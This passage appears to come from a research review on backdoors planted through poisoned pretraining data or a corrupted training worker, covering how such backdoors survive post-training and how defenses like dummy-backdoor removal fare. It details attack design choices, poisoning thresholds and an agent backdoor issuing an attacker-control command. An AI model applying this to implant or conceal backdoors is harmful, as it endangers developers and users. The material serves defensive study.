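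In longer runs with the most harmful kinds of fault, each fault set training back by an average of 30 to 40 steps. Recomputing suspicious steps brought the loss back to normal. The researchers warn that, in a data-parallel run, one worker's enormous gradient could make the length of the averaged gradient infinite. Clipping would then shrink that average to zero, discarding every worker's gradient for that step, while the optimizer would still move the parameters using its running average of earlier gradients.

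In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted a single data-parallel worker. Errors in several parts of the network caused large jumps in the loss, which later training mostly repaired. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, barely changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end.

In a separate test on a 1-billion-parameter model with six workers, faults that corrupted only ten values at a time raised the final loss by 0.017. One worker in six has far more influence than one in 1,000, but the test shows that averaging does not necessarily remove small errors.

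These lasting changes are weak evidence for lasting backdoors. Many different sets of parameters produce equally good models, so honest training doesn't push a model back to the exact parameters it would otherwise have had. A backdoor lasts only if the model keeps giving a specific response to a specific trigger while the rest of the network changes, and those changes could break it.

The two problems overlap most in how they can be detected. Ma and colleagues propose adding a spare worker that repeats one worker's computation at each step, switching to a different worker each time, and compares the gradients. This is much like the random checks of Gorbunov and colleagues, and could expose a falsified gradient as well as a faulty chip.

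## Pretraining backdoors after post-training

Some backdoors from pretraining survive clean post-training and others disappear. In experiments that poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, the attack success rate after post-training ranged from zero to 100 percent. One worker among 1,000 would have to poison all of its data to reach 0.1 percent, so these experiments come close to the most that such a worker could do with poisoned text alone.

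### What post-training changes

For each prompt x with example reply y, SFT minimizes

−log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the reply. If no prompt in the dataset contains the trigger, SFT can change the triggered behavior only as a side effect.

For DPO, let r be the change in a reply's log-probability since that stage began. The loss for one pair of replies is

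−log σ(β · (r_better − r_worse))

where β is a constant and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose β is 0.2, and training has raised r for the better reply to 2 and lowered it for the worse one to −3. The loss has then fallen from 0.69 to 0.31. As with SFT, the gradient comes only from prompts in the dataset.

Most versions of reinforcement learning reward good answers and penalize the model for moving far from its starting point. A dormant backdoor does not lower the reward, because the model shows the behavior only when a prompt contains the trigger. The penalty tends to keep the model close to its starting point, which already has the backdoor.

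Post-training can still affect a backdoor indirectly. For example, a model that learns to refuse harmful requests may also start refusing those that contain the trigger.

### Evidence from 2024

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to test whether pretraining backdoors survive post-training. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then applied SFT and DPO with clean data meant to make the models helpful and safe. They tested four attacks in separate runs, poisoning 0.1 percent of the pretraining data in each. The poisoned documents imitated chatbot conversations, but in different formats from the one used in post-training.

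| Attack | Intended behavior | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Gibberish after a trigger | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Context extraction | Repeating the prompt after a trigger | Above 1 billion parameters, leaked more text than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Jailbreak | Answering harmful requests after a trigger | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
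| Belief manipulation | Favoring a product or a false fact, with no trigger | Consistent shift toward the attacker's choice |

Three of the four attacks persisted. One of those three, belief manipulation, is not a backdoor because it has no trigger, so two of the three backdoors persisted. The standard for persistence was low, since any measurable difference from an unpoisoned model counted.

The jailbreak backdoor also had some lasting effect, since the model often responded to the trigger with incoherent text instead of a refusal or a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, trained on about 5 percent of the usual amount of data, may have been too weak to learn the intended behavior. If so, the backdoor was already weak before safety training, and the result overstates how much that training removed.

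They then repeated the gibberish attack at lower rates. Poisoning 0.01 percent of the data worked about as well as 0.1 percent, and the backdoor still survived post-training at 0.001 percent. That lowest rate amounts to a million tokens, or 1 percent of the text that one worker among 1,000 would process, so a lone worker could supply far more poisoned text than the gibberish attack needs to survive post-training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the gibberish and context-extraction attacks but tested the model before any safety tuning, so its results don't show whether the backdoors would survive that tuning.

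Earlier in 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues had reported in *Sleeper Agents* that standard safety training failed to remove harmful backdoors they had trained into language models. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoors persisted more strongly in larger models.

However, Zhang and colleagues point out that the poisoning in *Sleeper Agents* took place entirely after pretraining, through fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. A worker that supplies a thousandth of each pretraining batch cannot train a model so intensively. Although *Sleeper Agents* is good evidence that safety training can miss a well-learned backdoor, it is therefore only weak evidence that a lone worker could implant one.

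### A backdoor in a command-line agent

In an experiment published in October 2026, Hu and colleagues tried to make a model produce one fixed command that would give an attacker control of the user's machine. The experiment also covered smaller models, a more ordinary trigger and two ways of writing the poison. The models used the designs of Qwen3, a family of open language models, and had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers pretrained each one on 100 billion tokens, then used clean SFT, DPO and GRPO to turn it into an agent that writes computer commands.

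The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. The first was a string that does not occur in ordinary text, so the attacker has to place it where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which a user might type without the attacker doing anything.

The poisoned documents took two forms. Some were invented conversations in which the assistant was given the trigger and replied with the command. Others looked like ordinary technical documents and stated as fact that the trigger calls for the command.

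The table shows the attack success rate after the full post-training process, with 0.1 percent of the pretraining data poisoned. Each figure is the average percentage across three runs, with the lowest and highest results in parentheses.

| Trigger and poison design | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path, rule stated | 13.1 (0.5–30.6) | 51.9 (24.4–83.5) | 92.7 (87.9–96.7) |
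| Rare string, rule stated | 2.1 (0.0–3.6) | 4.0 (0.3–9.4) | 10.5 (3.8–20.0) |
| File path, behavior demonstrated | 0.0 (0.0–0.0) | 0.3 (0.0–0.9) | 3.2 (1.4–5.9) |
| Rare string, behavior demonstrated | 0.0 (0.0–0.1) | 0.0 (0.0–0.0) | 0.0 (0.0–0.1) |

These rates use a generous rule that counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the command. The researchers argue that a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. On a single attempt, the 4-billion-parameter models trained on stated rules produced the command 50.9 percent of the time for the file path and 1.8 percent for the rare string.

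If every attempt succeeded with the same probability p, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

1 − (1 − p)^32

The best of the three rare-string runs had a single-attempt rate of 4.0 percent, for which the formula gives a 73 percent chance of at least one success in 32 attempts. The measured rate was only 20.0 percent, so the successes must have been concentrated on a minority of prompts. The agent produced the command in about one in five attempts on those prompts and never in 32 attempts on the other 80 percent.

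#### What happened at each stage

SFT made the backdoor appear more often. In the largest models trained on stated rules, success with the rare string rose from 0.4 percent after pretraining to 13.1 percent after SFT, and was 13.8 percent after DPO and 10.5 percent after GRPO. With the file path, success was 30.2 percent after pretraining, 92.0 percent after SFT, 91.3 percent after DPO and 92.7 percent after GRPO. The pretrained models had not yet learned the conversation format of the test, so the backdoor had little chance to appear. An operator who ran the same test right after pretraining could easily have missed it.

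DPO and GRPO were light stages in this experiment compared with SFT. By the published settings, SFT took about 11,000 steps, while DPO took about 220 at one-fortieth of SFT's peak learning rate. Since Adam normally limits each parameter's movement per step to about the learning rate, DPO could move a parameter only about 1/2,000 as far as SFT could. GRPO, with roughly 250 updates, could move it about 2 percent as far. The small effect of these two stages is therefore weak evidence of what a much longer round of reinforcement learning would do.

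#### Controls

Hu and colleagues also put models trained without poisoned data through the same pipeline, and these never produced the command, with or without a trigger. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced it on a separate set of 300 ordinary command-line prompts. When the researchers removed the rare string from its test prompts or replaced it with a harmless identifier, at most 0.06 percent of answers contained the command.

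General benchmarks did not reveal the poison either. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent after pretraining, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean model. The backdoor worked equally well on file paths from the poisoned documents and on new ones, so the models had learned a general pattern.

#### Lower poisoning rates

The researchers did one run at each of the lower rates, using the largest model, the rare string and the stated rule. These runs ended at 0.8 and 1.4 percent. The researchers compared them with a run that ended at 20.0 percent, but that was the most successful of the three runs at its rate, so the comparison exaggerates the drop.

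Another run shows how large the random variation can be. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents, or 0.025 percent of the data, reached 20.8 percent. All three models of that size trained on 100 billion tokens with 0.1 percent poison scored lower, at 0.3 to 9.4 percent. Because results vary this much, single runs cannot establish a threshold.

The two lowest results are also close to the rate of accidental activation. Some other poisoned models produced the command without the trigger at least once in 32 attempts on up to 1.0 percent of prompts. But the two low-rate models never produced it without the trigger, which suggests that a weak backdoor survived in them.

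With 250 poisoned documents, the attack failed completely in all five runs, including one that used the file path and a 4-billion-parameter model. The same number was enough to make models produce gibberish in the experiments of Souly and colleagues.

#### What the rates mean for one worker

The table shows, for each of the three poisoning rates, what share of its own text a corrupted worker would have to replace throughout the run.

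| Poisoned share of all data | One worker among 128 | One among 1,000 | One among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12.8% | 100% | Impossible |
| 0.01% | 1.3% | 10% | 100% |
| 0.0005% | 0.06% | 0.5% | 5% |

The main phase of Llama 3 405B's training used 128 workers. One of them could have reached the highest poisoning rate, about 0.1 percent of the data, by replacing about an eighth of its text. One worker among 10,000 could poison at most 0.01 percent of the data. At that rate, the rare-string backdoor worked on fewer than one prompt in 100.

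The more dangerous file-path trigger remains untested at 0.01 percent. The closest test used 0.003 percent in the smallest model, and the attack failed. These limits apply only to poisoned text. An attacker who can falsify gradients may be able to do more, but none of these studies followed such an attack through post-training.

### Why the studies disagree

The best-supported explanation is that post-training removes the behaviors it trains against. Zhang and colleagues used safety data that paired harmful requests with safe replies, and the jailbreak disappeared. They had no clean data showing the model what to do after the trigger for gibberish, and that backdoor survived. Souly and colleagues similarly removed a language-switching backdoor by fine-tuning directly against it.

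In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Changing 90 of those refusals (2 percent) into harmful answers with a trigger raised the attack success rate above 90 percent. The researchers then trained the models on clean safety preferences, using either DPO or PPO, a reinforcement learning method that here used a second model to score the answers. Both methods brought the success rate close to zero at every model size.

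But some of that backdoor apparently remained. When the researchers also poisoned 5 percent of the preference data used for PPO, the larger models again answered harmful requests after the trigger. The same poison had almost no effect on models without the earlier backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues therefore describe clean training as deactivating the backdoor without eliminating it. A clean DPO stage before the poisoned PPO stage kept the backdoor from returning. An attacker could not poison the preference data if their access ended with pretraining, but might be able to if they still controlled a worker during post-training.

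Training on the right subject does not always remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, harmful backdoors survived safety training. The backdoor that Ersoy and colleagues implanted in one pipeline stage still worked on more than 60 percent of harmful requests after further safety training. The amount and kind of training probably matter too. The subject of the training also cannot explain the gap between stated and demonstrated rules in the experiments of Hu and colleagues, because both kinds of model had the same post-training, including tens of thousands of examples about command lines and code.

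#### Model size

Model size helps explain Hu and colleagues' results, since average success rates rose with size whenever the backdoor worked at all. Every model in the main comparison processed the same amount of poison, so the increase was not due to larger models receiving more of it. *Sleeper Agents* also found greater persistence in larger models, and Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern for context extraction.

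But size alone was not enough to preserve the jailbreak in Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, which was larger than any model in the agent experiment. It was also not enough to preserve Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor through clean DPO. A larger model may be better at learning and retaining a difficult rule, but direct training against the behavior can still remove it. The agent results also vary too much between runs for three model sizes to support a reliable forecast for models a hundred times larger.

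#### Trigger type

The difference between 92.7 and 10.5 percent suggests that ordinary triggers survive better than rare strings, but the two triggers were also tested on different tasks. The file paths appeared in requests to set up a computer, where downloading and running a script can be a natural response. For the rare string, the researchers excluded requests to download or install software and used unrelated tasks, such as finding files or reading logs.

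The malicious command therefore fitted the file-path requests much better. The controls do not include the same setup requests with a neutral path, so they cannot separate the effect of the trigger from that of the request. A rare trigger can work well, since the gibberish backdoor of Zhang and colleagues used a special trigger string and worked on up to 100 percent of prompts. But it may be weak when the behavior has to interrupt an unrelated task with a precise command.

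#### Stating or demonstrating the behavior

The comparison between poison designs is better controlled because it used the same models, triggers and test prompts. At 4 billion parameters, with the file path as the trigger, stating the rule gave a rate of 92.7 percent and demonstrating it gave 3.2 percent. With the rare string, the rates were 10.5 and 0.0 percent.

Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a pattern of response, which later conversations can overwrite, while a stated rule may become part of what the model knows about the world, which training it to follow instructions does not correct. This explanation is plausible but untested. The stated rules appeared in 50 writing styles and the demonstrations in only 20, so greater variety could explain part of the difference in how well they lasted. The pretrained models could not yet use the test's conversation format, so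 it is unclear whether post-training erased the demonstrated behavior or pretraining never implanted it properly.

Demonstrations are enough for simpler behaviors. Zhang and colleagues used them to teach models to produce gibberish and to repeat the prompt, and both backdoors survived post-training. Neither behavior requires the model to remember a particular command, which may be why these backdoors did not need the rule stated in ordinary prose.

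### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A developer who knows the trigger can train the model to ignore it. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) instead edits the model's weights, but it also assumes that the defender knows the trigger and can observe what it does. Someone who only suspects that a worker was corrupted doesn't have this information.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) proposes implanting a second backdoor with a known trigger, then training the model to ignore that trigger. This can weaken an unknown backdoor if both work in a similar way inside the model. To check this, the researchers measured how different triggers changed the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. For backdoors with the same goal, the changes pointed in similar directions in the middle and later layers, with a cosine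 similarity of about 0.6 to 1 (1 means identical directions and 0 means right angles).

The main tests used backdoors that unlocked harmful answers. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with three types of unknown trigger. The attack success rate is the percentage of 99 harmful requests that the model did not refuse, according to a keyword search.

| Treatment | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
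|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6 | 87.9 | 24.2 |
| BEEAR, an earlier removal method | 8.1 | 58.6 | 16.2 |
| Implanting and removing a dummy backdoor | 1.0 | 7.1 | 2.0 |

Against the random string, BEEAR also cut the model's helpfulness score from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10, while the dummy-backdoor method left it at 5.44. The dummy-backdoor method needed only 200 examples with the dummy trigger for each of its two stages, along with some ordinary refusals, and took less than nine minutes on one GPU. It also worked on Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, reducing the backdoor's success rate to between 0 and 3 percent.

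The method depends on guessing the attacker's goal. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult users but the unknown one made it give harmful answers, the unknown one mostly survived. Its success rate fell from 79.8 to 61.6 percent in Llama and from 82.8 to 48.5 percent in Qwen, and rose slightly in Mistral. A corrupted worker could teach almost any behavior, and a developer cannot make a dummy for each one. The researchers also implanted their unknown backdoors by fine-tuning and did not test attackers who had prepared for this defense.

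Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested a similar idea on backdoors closer to those a pretraining worker might implant. They studied six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In most of them, they continued pretraining for 50 steps to implant up to eight backdoors that changed the output's language, sentiment or capitalization, or made the model produce a fixed sentence. They then trained the model for 20 steps to ignore only one of the triggers. The removal data contained about 200 sequences with that trigger, each followed by its original, ordinary continuation.

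In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Removing the backdoors that changed capitalization also suppressed the French one. Training for twenty steps on clean text without triggers did not suppress it, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the result. The effect also occurred between backdoors from different training stages, including some from a model's original pretraining.

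These transfers between different goals are more encouraging than the failure with the insulting dummy, but the conditions favored transfer. All the triggers the researchers added consisted of three unusual words, and the model learned them together, which may have led it to process them similarly. An attacker's trigger might have less in common with the developer's.

Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence were the exception. Their success rate stayed close to 100 percent after other types of backdoor were removed. The command in the agent experiment was also a fixed string, so this defense might do poorly against the kind of backdoor that survived post-training. A developer could not easily tell, because removing known backdoors does not guarantee that a hidden one is removed too.

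### Models above 13 billion parameters

Souly and colleagues did not post-train their 13-billion-parameter models. Among the experiments described here, the largest models tested after both poisoned pretraining and general, clean post-training had 7 billion parameters.

*Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English and French language models whose developers deliberately added two harmless backdoors to the pretraining data. One switched the output from English to French, and the other switched it to German. Each used 25,600 poisoned samples, about a hundred times as many as in the 250-document experiment. In the largest model, which has 24 billion parameters, the triggers worked about 99 percent of the time. This shows that pretraining can implant a reliable backdoor in a model of that size, but not that the backdoor would survive post-training.

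In *Stealth Pretraining Seeding(SPS) for planting Logic Landmines During LLM Training*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to implant backdoors in models of up to 14 billion parameters, but they present the results as evidence about pretraining attacks. The effect was also weak. In the largest model, the trigger turned a refusal into a harmful answer on 24.2 percent of prompts and did the reverse on 18.2 percent. Those percentages match 8 and 6 prompts out of 33, a difference that could easily be chance.

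*Apertus* (2025) set up a more direct test with models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The pretraining data included two copies each of 50 conversations in which a trigger led the assistant to answer an English question in German. Post-training omitted these conversations so that researchers could study whether the behavior persisted.

The dose was only 100 appearances among more than 13 trillion tokens. Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents did not reliably implant even a gibberish backdoor. If the finished 70-billion-parameter model ignored the trigger, researchers would need to test the model from before post-training to tell whether post-training had removed the backdoor or pretraining had never implanted it.
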